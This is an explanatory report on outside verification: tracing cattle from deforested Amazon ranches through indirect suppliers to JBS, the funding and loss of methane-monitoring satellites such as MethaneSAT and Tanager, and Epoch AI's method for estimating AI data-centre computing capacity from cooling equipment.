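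If the slaughterhouse also had the permit for A's sale to B, it would know that 300 of the 500 cattle came from A. But a permit covers a batch, not individual animals. Suppose B sells 250 of the 500 to this slaughterhouse and the rest to a competitor. Only 200 were born on B, so at least 50 of the slaughterhouse's 250 must be from A, and all 250 could be.

An owner with several properties can, without involving another rancher, raise cattle on recently cleared land and declare the sale from a clean property in the same municipality. One cattle establishment can legally include several properties, so there may be no permit for moving animals between them. Gibbs and colleagues call the properties missing from the permits "unlisted", and 36 percent of direct suppliers had at least one. Where a direct supplier had cleared forest on an unlisted property, a check of the listed property would have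 found clearing in only 27 percent of cases.

Owners can also redraw a boundary to leave out a clearing, or get a permit that names a clean farm where the cattle never lived. O Liberal's *Auditoria do TAC da Carne aponta irregularidades em 8,17% da amostra* covers the federal prosecutors' latest audit of meatpackers in Pará, published in August 2026. It lists 12,921 records under registry problems and altered boundaries, along with some irregular transit permits. Some of these may not be fraud, since an owner may have a good reason to correct a boundary. Another 19,805 records concern productivity. A farm that sells more cattle than its pasture could feed is probably selling animals from somewhere else.

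### How much forest clearing the checks miss

Gibbs and colleagues matched transit permits from 2013 to 2018 with property maps and with PRODES, Brazil's yearly survey of clearings. They looked at 71 slaughterhouses whose owners had signed agreements not to buy cattle from deforested land. A property counted as an indirect supplier if it sold cattle to a direct supplier within the two years before that supplier sold to one of these slaughterhouses. The researchers counted clearings larger than 6.25 hectares from 2009 onwards.

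| Where the clearing took place, 2009–2017 | Hectares | Routinely monitored? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct suppliers' listed properties | 176,512 | Yes |
| Direct suppliers' unlisted properties | 204,670 | No |
| Indirect suppliers' listed properties | 315,222 | No |
| Indirect suppliers' unlisted properties | 224,556 | No |

Of the total of about 920,000 hectares cleared, 81 percent was on properties that the slaughterhouses did not monitor. The true figures are probably higher, because the researchers could map only 37 percent of the properties that sold cattle, though these accounted for 66 percent of the cattle sold. They mapped a smaller share of indirect suppliers than of direct ones, so more of the uncounted clearing is likely to be on indirect suppliers' land.

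Direct suppliers bought from an average of six indirect suppliers a year, and about 20 percent of indirect suppliers had cleared forest. If a rancher picked six at random, the chance that none had cleared forest would be 0.8⁶, or 26 percent. Many ranches buy from fewer than six, so they are less likely to buy from one that cleared forest. Even so, while only 16 percent of direct suppliers had clearing on their own listed property, 56 percent either had clearing there or had bought from an indirect supplier that had cleared forest.

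The number of cattle linked to deforestation rose from 3.8 million to 21.6 million, or from 14 to 80 percent of all the cattle these slaughterhouses killed. The higher figure counts a direct supplier's whole herd even if only some of its animals came from a ranch with clearing. In the example above, all 500 cattle would count, including the 200 born on B.

Indirect suppliers that had cleared forest sold only about 3.6 million cattle to direct suppliers that hadn't. Adding these to the original 3.8 million gives 7.4 million, or 27 percent of the slaughter. This total is approximate, because some of the 3.6 million may have gone to other buyers and the study doesn't count ranches further back in the chain. Gibbs and colleagues count whole herds because the agreements apply to properties and nobody can separate the animals once they have mixed. Their 80 percent is a reasonable estimate of the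 share of cattle the slaughterhouses couldn't vouch for, but it greatly overstates the share that had lived on a ranch that cleared forest.

The study also contains some evidence that the agreements moved the problem to indirect suppliers. Before the agreements, 36 percent of direct suppliers had cleared forest, compared with 33 percent of indirect suppliers. Afterwards, among properties that still had forest to clear, the figures were 28 percent for direct suppliers and 40 percent for indirect ones. Direct suppliers may have stopped clearing to keep their buyers, which was the purpose of the agreements. But 11,328 ranches also switched from direct to indirect supply during the study period. A rancher who sold to a neighbour after slaughterhouses blocked him would appear in the data as the same kind of switch. Ranchers also change roles for other reasons, and the permits don't record why.

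### JBS's promise to trace its indirect suppliers

JBS, the world's largest meat company, first promised to solve this problem in 2009. After a Greenpeace investigation, it and Brazil's three other largest beef processors agreed to stop buying cattle linked to deforestation, whether legal or illegal. According to Greenpeace, they were to extend their monitoring to indirect suppliers by 2011. Meatpackers also signed legally binding agreements with federal prosecutors, but these prohibit only illegal clearing.

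JBS missed the 2011 deadline and later set new ones. In TRT World's *Europe stores shun Brazil beef over Amazon deforestation links*, the company said it had blocked more than 14,000 suppliers, but conceded that the challenge was to achieve "this same control over the suppliers of its suppliers". It promised a new platform that would remove deforestation from its indirect supply chain by 2025. AidEnvironment (2025), a research group, lists two more JBS targets: to end illegal deforestation by direct suppliers and the first tier of indirect ones by the end of 2025, and to end all deforestation in its cattle supply chain by 2030. In November 2025, Human Rights Watch's *JBS Still Can’t Root Out Illegal Ranches from Its Supply Chain* found that JBS's slaughterhouses still generally couldn't identify their indirect suppliers.

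Euromeat News' *JBS achieves its best result in the TAC Livestock audit* reports that 94 percent of JBS's purchases complied in one cycle of the prosecutors' audits, up from 83 percent in the previous one. That is a real improvement, but these audits have covered only purchases from direct suppliers. Ranch B would pass, so JBS could score 100 percent while buying all 300 of Ranch A's calves through B.

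Audit results also depend on who takes part. For the cycle published in August 2026, prosecutors summoned 54 slaughter companies in Pará, and only 14 completed the audit. Those 14 handled 89 percent of the state's cattle, and their non-compliance rate was 8.17 percent, about twice the 4 percent prosecutors tolerate. Prosecutors ran automatic checks on the companies that submitted no audit. Among the companies in this group that had signed an agreement, the checks flagged 33 percent of the cattle. Part of the difference may come from the method, because an audited company can show that an apparent clearing was a false alarm or had a permit.

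JBS says it has checked its Amazon suppliers by satellite since 2010 and automatically blocks farms with illegal clearing. For ranches further back in the supply chain, it relies on an online platform where direct suppliers register and "can indicate the origin of purchased animals", according to a company statement published by Earthsight, an investigative group. JBS said that by January 2026 it would buy only from registered suppliers. But a registered supplier can still leave out a ranch, and if B leaves A off its list, JBS needs the transit permits to notice.

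Meatpackers argue that they can't trace indirect suppliers without a national system, as Bloomberg's *JBS Deforestation-Risk Exposure Tops Meat Rank, Study Shows* (2023) reports. No company can compel a state to open its records, but JBS could refuse to buy from B unless B handed over the permits for the calves it bought. JBS would lose some suppliers to less demanding competitors, which is a good reason to apply the same rule to every slaughterhouse.

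The missing records also protect the company from its critics. When Greenpeace linked JBS to cattle from illegal land, JBS replied that the group hadn't shown that those animals reached its slaughterhouses. Without individual identification, it would have been very hard for either side to prove whether they had. JBS also blocked the farm and demanded an explanation from the farmer.

### Two direct suppliers in 2025

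*JBS caught buying cattle from farms in Amazon*, published by the advocacy group Mighty Earth in April 2026, describes a simpler case in which two farms in Pará sold directly to JBS. It reports that the farms, Fazenda Esperança and Fazenda Jaguari, had nearly 1,400 hectares of deforestation and 89 fire alerts between them in 2025. Brazil's DETER alert system had flagged the clearing, and the group's analysts confirmed it in satellite images. Transit permits showed that both farms supplied JBS slaughterhouses between September and December, after the alerts. The group says JBS did not respond to its questions about the farms.

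Timing might explain these purchases, though indirect suppliers can't. The prosecutors' audits use the yearly PRODES map, so a farm that burned in August could still pass in October, even though the DETER alerts were already public. The definition of deforestation could matter too, because PRODES doesn't count burned forest as cleared unless the canopy is gone. Mighty Earth's *Rapid Response #7* (2026) attributes all 1,063 hectares of the damage at Fazenda Jaguari to fire. The case is strong evidence that JBS bought from farms with recent, publicly flagged damage, but weaker evidence that it broke the prosecutors' protocol.

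Mighty Earth's evidence on a third farm, Fazenda Asa Branca, is less direct. The farm is an indirect supplier, and the group used cattle transfers from 2018 to 2022 to connect it to a JBS slaughterhouse, a link it calls "potential". The images are no worse than those of the other two farms, but the transfer records are older and there is an extra ranch between the farm and the slaughterhouse.

In November 2026, a coalition that includes Mighty Earth filed 14 complaints with European authorities, accusing JBS of laundering the proceeds of illegal deforestation. The complaints cite an AidEnvironment study linking JBS's suppliers to more than 6.5 million hectares of Amazon deforestation, about half of it linked to direct suppliers, according to The Rio Times' *Beef Giant JBS Faces Laundering Complaints* (2026). No court or regulator has tested the claims. JBS said it could not evaluate them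 because it had not received the data or methodology, according to the Associated Press' *Meat-packer JBS faces complaints filed in Europe*.

That reply is reasonable, because estimates of this kind vary widely with the method. The estimate of 6.5 million hectares is seven times what Gibbs and colleagues found for all 71 slaughterhouses in their study, though that study covered only two states and ended in 2017. An earlier estimate by the Brazilian research institute Imazon, reported by Bloomberg, was 9.7 million hectares, but it covered all land from which JBS could buy, including at-risk forest that was still standing. Without knowing the method, a reader can't tell how much of the 6.5 million hectares is based on recorded sales and how much on assumptions about who sold to whom.

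### Tags and transit permits

Each proposed remedy would reveal something different about the 500 cattle in the example.

| Check | What it would reveal | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Map of clearings and B's boundary | Nothing wrong | In use |
| Transit permits for B's purchases | 300 came from A, but not which ones | Prosecutors plan to check indirect suppliers; public access is limited |
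| Tags fitted on ranch A | Which 300 came from A | Due in Pará by the end of 2030, and nationally by 2032 |

Individually numbered ear tags would solve the mixing problem, because a slaughterhouse could reject the 300 cattle from A and accept the other 200. But someone has to fit the tags before the calves leave A. If B's workers fit them when the calves arrive, all 500 will appear to come from B.

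Pará announced a tagging programme in 2023. Ranchers had until January 2026 to identify cattle and until January 2027 to finish the whole herd, according to Reuters' *Brazil Amazonian state postpones cattle tracking key to preventing deforestation* (2025). On 1 December 2025 the state's animal health agency was still promoting the January start. Human Rights Watch's *Delay on Tracing Cattle Endangers Brazil’s Amazon* (2026) reports that Governor Helder Barbalho postponed the programme the next day to 31 December 2030, complaining that international markets had not rewarded Pará for its effort. The national plan is slower, with individual identification starting between 2027 and 2029, according to Datamars, a company that sells tags. Every animal will need a tag before any movement only in the last phase, from 2030 to 2032.

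JBS has promised to give small ranchers in Pará 2 million tags. By September 2025 it had delivered 123,765, and 65,902 of those were on animals, according to eFeedLink's *Brazil's JBS expands cattle tracking efforts in Pará's Amazon region* (2025). In a separate pilot, the environmental group Amigos da Terra offered 70,000 tags, and 26,000 cattle were tagged in 20 months. Correio Braziliense's *Projetos ampliam rastreabilidade bovina e requalificação de produtores no Pará* (2026) reports the group's estimate that the tagged share of the state's cattle could rise from 0.2 percent in 2025 to 30.2 percent in 2030, or about 7.5 million animals. That would require about a hundred times the pilot's pace, and seven in ten cattle would still be untagged at the state's deadline.

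The cost of tags is one obstacle, and the requirement to restore forest is another. Another pilot invited small ranchers in Pará to bring their farms into compliance so they could sell to monitored slaughterhouses again. Of 96 whose properties the organisers visited, six agreed, 73 refused and 17 were undecided. Joining meant restoring forest on illegally cleared land, and 38 said they would take part only if that requirement changed. Of these, 23 objected only to losing pasture they had just paid to improve. A rancher in that position has a strong reason to keep selling through someone like B.

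Transit permits could help sooner because they already exist. *Cadastro Ambiental e Guia de Trânsito podem rastrear origem do gado* (Queiroz, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a Brazilian coalition on climate, forests and agriculture called on the government to link the permits to the property registry. Prosecutors already link the two records for direct suppliers and plan to add indirect suppliers in future audits.

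Publishing every permit would also let outsiders check the chain, but the permits contain personal information, which is why Gibbs and colleagues couldn't publish their data. A service could instead tell buyers whether a ranch's suppliers have cleared forest, without showing them the permits. Two tools, Visipec and Selo Verde, already use transit permits to help buyers monitor indirect suppliers, although restricted access to the data has hampered them. A service that hid the permits could help buyers avoid suppliers that have cleared forest, but a journalist or campaigner testing a buyer's claim would still need the permits or an independent audit of them.

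Permits without tags also leave buyers with a hard choice about mixed herds. If the slaughterhouses in the study had rejected every direct supplier linked to clearing, they would have lost 80 percent of their cattle. A more practical rule would give B time to stop buying from A and block B only if it continued.

### The European rule on location

The EU deforestation regulation is due to apply from 30 December 2026, and six months later for small businesses, according to the law firm Matheson's *EU Deforestation Regulation* (2026). Importers must show that beef was produced legally and not on land deforested after 2020. They must also give the location of every establishment where the cattle were kept. B's coordinates alone would not be enough, because the calves also lived on A. Unlike the meatpackers' current checks, the regulation therefore requires importers to identify indirect suppliers.

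A European inspector can compare each listed location with satellite images, but can't tell from the images whether the list is complete. If B claims that all 500 cattle were born on its land, the importer will submit one location, which shows no deforestation. To expose the omission, the inspector would need Brazilian transit permits or tags fitted at birth. The regulation gives exporters a reason to produce those records, but it doesn't create them.

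The regulation is also limited because it affects less than 6 percent of Brazil's beef. Around 70 percent stays in the country, and Europe takes 18.8 percent of exports, according to the Associated Press. A meatpacker could reserve its best-documented cattle for Europe and sell the rest elsewhere without any change on ranch A. Gibbs and colleagues warn against this separation and point to a domestic measure that might cover more cattle. Brazil's banking federation announced that from 2025, slaughterhouses would have to monitor direct and indirect suppliers to obtain credit.

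The leather industry has lobbied the EU to exclude leather from the regulation, arguing that a by-product of beef doesn't drive deforestation. Mighty Earth replies that tracing leather relies on the same supply chain as tracing beef. The industry may be right about why ranchers clear forest, but an exemption would let a hide from ranch A enter the EU without anyone stating where the animal lived.

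### What imagery can add to the records

Satellites can sometimes show that cattle records are incomplete or implausible. Gibbs and colleagues used land-cover maps to identify 215,625 properties with at least 10 hectares of pasture in their study region, but they had matched fewer than half that number of properties to transit permits. Many of the others probably went unmatched because of spelling errors or rented land. Some may be moving cattle without permits, and inspectors could use the map to decide where to look. They could also compare pasture area with sales. If a property has 100 hectares of pasture and its permits show 2,000 fattened cattle leaving each year, either the permits are false or most of the animals grew up elsewhere.

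A satellite image can prove that ranch A was cleared, but not that a particular steer once lived there. Tracing the steer to ranch A requires a transit permit that someone filled in honestly, or a tag that someone fitted honestly, before the animal left.

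## Who owns the satellites and who can see the data?

Governments own most of the satellites used for the forest maps, and anyone can use their images for free. Methane data come from public agencies, a charity that built its own satellite, a company that works with another charity, and firms whose customers include the oil companies they observe. Whoever controls a satellite decides where it points and how much of its data the public can see.

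### Four ways to pay for monitoring

| Data | Owner of the satellites | Main source of money | Who can use the data | Delay before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel-2 and TROPOMI | European public bodies | Taxpayers | Anyone, for any purpose | Days |
| Landsat | US government | Taxpayers | Anyone, for any purpose | Days |
| PRODES and DETER | Brazilian, US and European public bodies | Taxpayers | Anyone | About a week for alerts, months for the yearly rate |
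| MethaneSAT | A subsidiary of the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) | Donors and New Zealand | Anyone who files a request, including businesses | No fixed period |
| Tanager, through Carbon Mapper | Planet | Donors and California | Non-commercial users | 30 days, often less for plumes |
| Tanager, through Planet | Planet | Customers | Customers | Up to 72 hours for a first estimate |
| GHGSat | GHGSat | Customers and investors | Customers, and some researchers through space agencies | Set by contract |
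| Kayrros | None of its own | Customers | Customers | Set by contract |

The Sentinel satellites belong to Copernicus, the European Union's Earth observation programme. Its free licence covers commercial use, so the French firm Kayrros can sell analysis of public images to energy traders and governments. A competitor or critic can download the same images and check the analysis.

Public ownership doesn't guarantee free data. In the 1980s the US government handed Landsat sales to a private company, and the price of an image rose above $4,000. After the archive became free in 2008, demand rose from about 50 images a day to several thousand.

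### The loss of MethaneSAT

EDF, a large US charity, wanted to show that a non-profit could build a first-rate methane instrument without waiting for a space agency. Its satellite cost $88 million to build and launch, and donors included the Bezos Earth Fund, according to Corporate Knights' *Requiem for a methane hunter*. EDF called it the first satellite developed by an environmental non-profit (Webb, 2025, *Satellite tracking oil and gas emissions goes dark*).

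New Zealand's government spent NZ$29 million (US$16.4 million) on MethaneSAT, including a control centre at the University of Auckland, according to ISS Tracker's *Investigation fails to determine root cause of MethaneSAT failure*. Corporate Knights puts the contribution at NZ$32 million. The partnership began in 2018, largely because of Rocket Lab, a company that launches from New Zealand, but the satellite grew too big for Rocket Lab's rocket and SpaceX launched it in March 2024. New Zealand's methane comes mostly from livestock, and the country's own scientists had told officials that the mission was "hopelessly oversold" for measuring it.

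The spacecraft had trouble from the first months. One of its three thrusters repeatedly malfunctioned, and the spacecraft went into safe mode several times, suspending normal work to protect itself. Mission control blamed increased solar activity for the safe modes. In March 2025 the project moved operations from Rocket Lab to Blue Canyon Technologies, the Colorado company that had built the spacecraft's body, and postponed the handover to Auckland.

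On 20 June 2025, a few days before the university was finally due to take over, MethaneSAT passed over a ground station in Svalbard at 01:44 UTC and appeared normal. At 02:40, over Antarctica, it did not respond (Via Satellite's *MethaneSAT Loses Contact With Satellite* (2025)). Operators tried to reach it nearly 400 times over 21 days. Photographs from other spacecraft showed it intact, with no debris nearby, but facing the wrong way.

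MethaneSAT published the findings of its investigation in November 2025. A single event had disabled either the flight computer or the power system, but investigators could not establish what the event was. They considered three causes most likely, and couldn't rank them:

- a failed circuit board in the flight computer;
- a failed component or board where the spacecraft's systems connect;
- a thruster fault that sent a high current into other systems.

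They thought a debris strike, a burst of radiation and several other causes much less likely, but could not exclude them.

Richard Easther, an Auckland astrophysicist who had advised the government, argues that EDF may have compromised on quality to keep to its schedule, and that electronics without radiation hardening may explain the satellite's safe modes. The investigation offers little support for radiation as the cause of the final failure. But investigators had very little evidence, because the last transmission contained no sign of a fault. MethaneSAT's own company also ran the inquiry, although outside experts agreed with its approach. Jon Coifman, a MethaneSAT spokesperson, told Corporate Knights that a NASA-type mission would have had "back-ups for the back-ups", but would have cost far more than the project could afford. He says the satellite was fully tested before launch.

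Easther's complaint about candour is better supported. In October 2024 the mission told RNZ (2025), New Zealand's public broadcaster, that the spacecraft was performing as expected, with no notable complications. A government timeline from the same month records Rocket Lab "managing recurring subsystem issues". Both could be true if such faults are common on new satellites, and New Zealand's space agency says it is satisfied that MethaneSAT was truthful. Still, the project was set up to make oil companies more open, and it gave the public little indication of its own problems. The faults don't cast doubt on the methane data, because they were in the spacecraft and not the sensor, which the New Zealand ministry in charge says "performed exceptionally well" (MBIE's *MethaneSAT Report*).

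The data also remained available after the satellite failed. By the end of 2025 the MethaneSAT team had given nearly 800 users access, released more than 180 scenes, and gone back to surveying priority areas by aircraft (MethaneSAT). Users had to fill in a request form, and the team could refuse an incomplete one. The terms were unusually generous. MethaneSAT's *Content License Terms of Use* (2025) let companies build and sell products based on its data on concentrations and emission rates.

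### The risk of relying on one satellite

MethaneSAT was meant to last five years but lasted 15 months, so its $88 million cost came to $70 million a year instead of about $18 million. These figures understate the loss to outside checking, because the same instrument can't be used in 2030 to check whether emissions have fallen. Its archive is a good baseline for 2024 and early 2025, but a different instrument would add its own errors to the comparison.

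A second satellite reduces this risk sharply if failures are independent. If each has a one in four chance of failing early, the chance of losing both is one in 16. The real chance is probably higher, because two satellites of the same design may share a flaw. The European programme replaces instruments before they stop working. TROPOMI was past its seven-year design life when Europe launched its successor, Sentinel-5, in August 2025. But Sentinel-5's pixels are about 7 km wide, so it can't supply the detail that MethaneSAT did.

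BARSC, a British trade association for remote-sensing companies, lists the replacements that MethaneSAT has considered: more aircraft surveys, applying its software to other satellites' data, and possibly a new spacecraft (BARSC). Aircraft can produce similar maps, but they need permission to enter a country's airspace, so a government that doesn't want its fields measured can keep them out.

### Who does what in the Tanager programme

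NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) developed the spectrometer for the Tanager satellites, Planet builds and runs them, and the non-profit Carbon Mapper turns the observations into public methane data. Donors paid for much of the project. Payload's *Carbon Mapper Spots First Methane Plumes From Tanager-1* reports that Carbon Mapper financed the first satellite's development, and NASA (2024) lists the High Tide Foundation, Bloomberg Philanthropies and the Grantham Foundation among the backers. Bloomberg announced a further $100 million in November 2025, partly for more satellites and partly for teams that help governments respond to leaks.

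Schmeisser and Gordon (2026) report in *The More We Look, the More We Find* that Tanager-2 went into orbit on 1 October 2026 and was returning images by early November. Their organisation, RMI, belongs to the coalition. Carbon Mapper's *The Tanager-2 Satellite Prepares for Launch* (2026) describes the satellite as the second of five. The fleet is intended to monitor up to 90 percent of the world's methane and carbon dioxide super-emitters.

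One of the five, which has not been built yet, will have a new design that records only shortwave infrared. Planet plans for it to image a strip 100 km wide, with about five times the area coverage of Tanager-1 and the same 30-metre pixels (Planet). Carbon Mapper (2026) expects it to be twice as sensitive to super-emitters and to launch as early as 2028. Carbon Mapper also expects the new technology to help measure diffuse emissions, which MethaneSAT used to measure.

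This arrangement protects the programme against the loss of one spacecraft, but Carbon Mapper depends on Planet's satellites. Planet supplies the observations under a data licence, which the two organisations extended in a contract covering 2026 to 2030 (Geo Week News). Planet also has other uses for the satellites, such as finding minerals and serving defence customers. If those uses paid better than methane work, Carbon Mapper would have to rely on its contract for observing time.

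### What Carbon Mapper publishes and what Planet sells

The same Tanager pass can produce both a free product and a paid one. Carbon Mapper's *Product Guide* (2024) describes the free one, which contains an image of each plume, the time and place, the estimated rate with its margin of error, and the sector the gas probably came from. It also includes methane maps of whole scenes and the outline of every area imaged. The outlines are essential because they let an outsider count the passes on which a site showed no plume.

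By policy, these products appear 30 days after the satellite's pass. Preliminary plume images can come out within 72 hours, but only when gas may endanger people in nearby buildings or when a Planet customer has bought the company's Methane Quicklook. A leak of 1 tonne an hour releases 72 tonnes in 72 hours and 720 tonnes in 30 days. Operators and regulators who receive direct notices from Carbon Mapper have a shorter wait.

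In practice, the public often gets plume data before whole-scene maps. According to a SpaceML software guide, as of late 2025 new plumes appeared in the catalogue within hours to days, while Tanager's whole-scene maps took weeks to months. A journalist could therefore learn of a plume well before getting the map needed to examine the surrounding noise.

Carbon Mapper calculates methane from radiance, a calibrated measurement of light, but it generally doesn't publish the radiance except as samples for research. Planet sells the radiance, along with a subscription, marketed to operators, for quarterly methane data on the Permian and Denver-Julesburg basins. An outsider can check how Carbon Mapper got from a methane map to an emission rate, but would usually have to buy the radiance to check the map itself. Maxar went wrong at the mapping step in the 2022 release test.

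Carbon Mapper's *Terms of Use* (2026) also limits what people can do with the free data. A regulator may use it for enforcement, a journalist for an investigation, and an operator to find and fix its own leaks. A hedge fund may not use it simply to trade commodities, and a charity may not put it in a report it sells to members. These limits preserve a market for paid licences, but they shut out some investors and data services that might have put pressure on leaking companies.

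Carbon Mapper can also end anyone's licence at any time, without giving a reason, and the user must then delete the data. Users may keep analyses they have already made but can't distribute them to anyone new. There is no sign that Carbon Mapper has used this power against a critic. Copernicus data would still be a safer choice for a researcher who wants others to be able to reproduce a result.

Another clause excludes people in countries under US economic sanctions. That seems to bar an Iranian regulator from using the portal to find leaks in the Zagros fields, where MethaneSAT measured some of the highest loss rates anywhere. The UN's alert system, which now receives Tanager data, may be able to reach officials to whom Carbon Mapper can't license data directly.

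### When the customers are the emitters

GHGSat, a Canadian company, sells images of methane plumes to oil and gas producers, among others, and a fund set up by OGCI's member companies was one of its early investors. These ties don't mean that its measurements are biased. GHGSat did well in the Arizona release tests, where it submitted its estimates without knowing the true emission rates. If it regularly skewed its figures, they would also be of little use to the governments and researchers who use them.

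Selective publication is a more realistic danger than false measurement. Suppose a gas plant's operator buys 20 satellite images of the plant, six of which show plumes, and publishes only the other 14. Every published image is genuine, but together they make a leaking plant look clean. To rule this out, the operator would have to commit in advance to publishing every image. Customers can also leave their worst sites off the order, and a supplier has little commercial reason to photograph a site that nobody is paying for.

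Satellite companies sometimes disclose leaks without being obliged to. In 2019 GHGSat was observing a mud volcano in western Turkmenistan when it found large plumes from gas equipment nearby. The company passed the news on through diplomats, and the leak stopped. Its staff published the discovery with academic colleagues.

Charities have ties to emitters too. In March 2026 Carbon Mapper began working with OGCI to get Tanager detections to local operators. The underlying detections are public (Pollution Online's *Tanager 2 Launch To Scale Up Carbon Mapper's Methane Impact* (2026)), so anyone can see if a large plume goes unmentioned. This makes the partnership easier to defend than OGCI's own satellite campaign, whose results stay with the operators.

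### When a government dislikes the result

A public body can come under attack for its measurements, as happened to INPE, Brazil's space institute. Its DETER alerts showed a steep rise in Amazon clearing in mid-2019. In July President Jair Bolsonaro called the figures false and suggested that INPE's director, Ricardo Galvão, was working for a non-governmental organisation. Galvão defended the data in public, and the government dismissed him on 2 August.

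The yearly PRODES survey confirmed the rise. In November INPE estimated that 9,762 square kilometres had been cleared in the year to July 2019, about 30 percent more than the year before. Replacing INPE's director had not changed the satellite images, which were free, so anyone who suspected the agency of exaggerating or giving in to pressure could check them.

Free images are less effective against delay. INPE's estimate for 2021, a 22 percent increase in deforestation, was dated 27 October, but the government released it on 18 November, after the COP26 climate conference in Glasgow had ended. Brazil had promised at the conference to end illegal deforestation. Other groups could have mapped the same clearings, but few could have done it within three weeks or with the same authority. A publication date announced in advance would have made the delay harder to explain.

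In the United States, the pressure has come through the budget. In May 2025 the White House proposed cutting NASA's Earth science funding by about half for fiscal year 2026. The plan would have shut down working instruments, including the Orbiting Carbon Observatories, which measure carbon dioxide. Congress rejected most of the cut to NASA science in January 2026. The administration said the plan reflected its spending priorities, and a government may reasonably decide to spend less on satellites. Even a failed proposal can do harm, because skilled staff leave and teams delay new instruments while they wait for the vote.

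California got involved in Tanager partly in case the federal government turned off its climate satellites. In 2016 Governor Jerry Brown said that if Donald Trump did so, the state would launch its own. This protection is incomplete because the spectrometer came from JPL, a federal laboratory that laid off about 550 people in October 2025 in what it called a reorganisation. But because donors, a state and a company are also involved, no single budget decision in Washington could switch off the satellites already in orbit.

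Governments keep some control over privately owned satellites. American companies need a federal licence to operate imaging satellites, and the government can restrict what they collect or sell on grounds of national security or foreign policy. A 1996 law stopped them from selling sharper images of Israel than foreign competitors offered, which for years meant a resolution limit of 2 metres. Such a limit hardly affects methane monitoring, for which 30-metre pixels are enough. An order to withhold all images of a war zone would affect it far more, because the order could cover gas fields there.

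In March 2025 the United States temporarily cut off Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images on an American government system. The US government controlled that access because it had bought the images. Monitoring groups that rely on images a government buys could lose access the same way, which is a good reason to use satellites from several countries, as the UN's methane observatory already does.

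### The case for paid and confidential data

Donations are not always the best way to fund satellites. GHGSat has sixteen in orbit, so losing one would reduce its capacity only slightly. Its subscription income also rises with demand, whereas a charity has to persuade its donors again for every new satellite. If all methane data were free immediately, operators would have less reason to subscribe, and there might be fewer satellites to collect it.

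Operators also know things that satellites can't detect, such as which valve was open, whether a crew was emptying a pipe, and who owned the site that day. A company is more likely to share its maintenance records with a partner who won't publish them immediately. Those records can help people find and repair the source of a plume, and help analysts learn which kinds of equipment cause large leaks.

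A short period of confidentiality can also prevent mistakes. UCLA's researchers apparently named the wrong company for the Eddy County site, and they might have avoided this if they had first written to the company privately and given it a week or two to reply. Carbon Mapper gives quality control as the reason for its usual delay.

These arguments justify a delay or a fee, but not permanent secrecy. An operator who gets 30 days' notice has time to fix a leak and dispute the attribution, and the public can still compare the plume with the company's report afterwards.

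## What can outsiders observe of AI development?

Outsiders can observe the buildings where companies develop AI and estimate from the equipment around them how much computing the buildings could do, but they can't see what the computers are doing.

A developer trains an AI model by running huge amounts of text, images or other data through it and repeatedly adjusting it. The largest models need tens of thousands of specialised chips or more, first for training and then for answering users. Companies keep these chips in data centres the size of large warehouses. The chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, so a data centre needs cooling equipment as well as a power supply. The builder usually needs permits for the data centre's generators.

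| Trace | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared land, foundations, roofs | When construction began and how far it has got | What the building will contain |
| Chillers and cooling towers | How much heat the site can remove, and so its power capacity | How hard the chips are working |
| Substations, generators, gas turbines | How much power the site could draw | Whether some of it serves neighbours |
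| Heat in a thermal image | Which equipment was running at that moment | Its output, and what happens at other times |
| Permits | Planned buildings, generators and turbines | Whether the company followed the plan |
| Chip sales | How much computing capacity exists in total | Where the chips are |

### From cooling fans to chips

Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, combines these traces in a public database of large AI data centres. Its researchers concentrate on cooling because it is a good clue to power, as one of them, Jean-Stanislas Denain, explains in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the steps:

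1. Find the site. Most leads come from news, company announcements and other databases. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, the researchers searched images of the county for freshly cleared land and recognised the buildings from an Amazon site in Indiana.
2. Confirm that it is a data centre. A warehouse can have the same shape, but it won't have rows of cooling units and backup generators with a substation nearby.
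3. Count and measure the cooling units, in images with pixels of 30 cm or less. A model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products gives each unit's capacity from features such as the number and width of its fans.
4. Convert cooling to power. The chips and the equipment that serves them directly use what engineers call IT power, and the whole site, including cooling and lighting, uses facility power.
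5. Convert power to chips. If the type of chip is unknown, the researchers infer it from estimates of which chips the owner had bought by then.
6. Convert chips to computing capacity, in units of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

The last three steps use these formulas:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

facility power = IT power × peak PUE

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × 1.74)

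H100-equivalents = number of chips × operations per second per chip ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

The cooling overhead allows for heat from sources other than the computers. Epoch AI assumes a peak power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others, unless it has better information. The factor of 1.74 covers the network and the rest of the server.

At the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which serves OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, the researchers had six sources on power. Some were direct reports and others were their own calculations from cooling equipment or chips. The six gave between 139 and 190 megawatts (MW) of facility power per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147. With a peak PUE of 1.4, that leaves 105 MW of IT power. Suppose the building is full of Nvidia B200 chips, which each use about 1.2 kilowatts and perform about 5 × 10¹⁵ operations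 a second. Then

number of chips = 105,000 ÷ (1.2 × 1.74) = about 50,000

H100-equivalents = 50,000 × 5 ÷ 1.979 = about 126,000

The lowest and highest of the six power figures would give about 48,000 and 65,000 chips. For the whole Abilene site, Epoch AI lists 824 MW of IT power and just over a million H100-equivalents, which is nearly the same computing capacity per megawatt as in this calculation.

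### How accurate the estimates are

The cooling step can work very well. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres wide, from which the model estimated a total capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

Epoch AI has obtained the true cooling capacity in only two cases, and its model's estimates were very close in both. In the other cases, it could compare the model's estimates only with other estimates, such as those based on a known number of chips, and the model's were 77 to 118 percent of those. The researchers had adjusted the model using some of the same reference values, so this is a weaker test than the methane releases in Arizona, where analysts submitted their answers before seeing the meter readings. Epoch AI's further analysis suggests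 that 80 percent of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For the Abilene building, that would mean a range of 75 to 147 MW, though the six sources probably narrow it.

Misidentifying the equipment causes larger errors. The researchers at first mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts (GW), far too much for a building of that size. The cooling model doesn't cover Amazon's standard data centres, which can each hold tens of thousands of chips, because they have no obvious fans outside.

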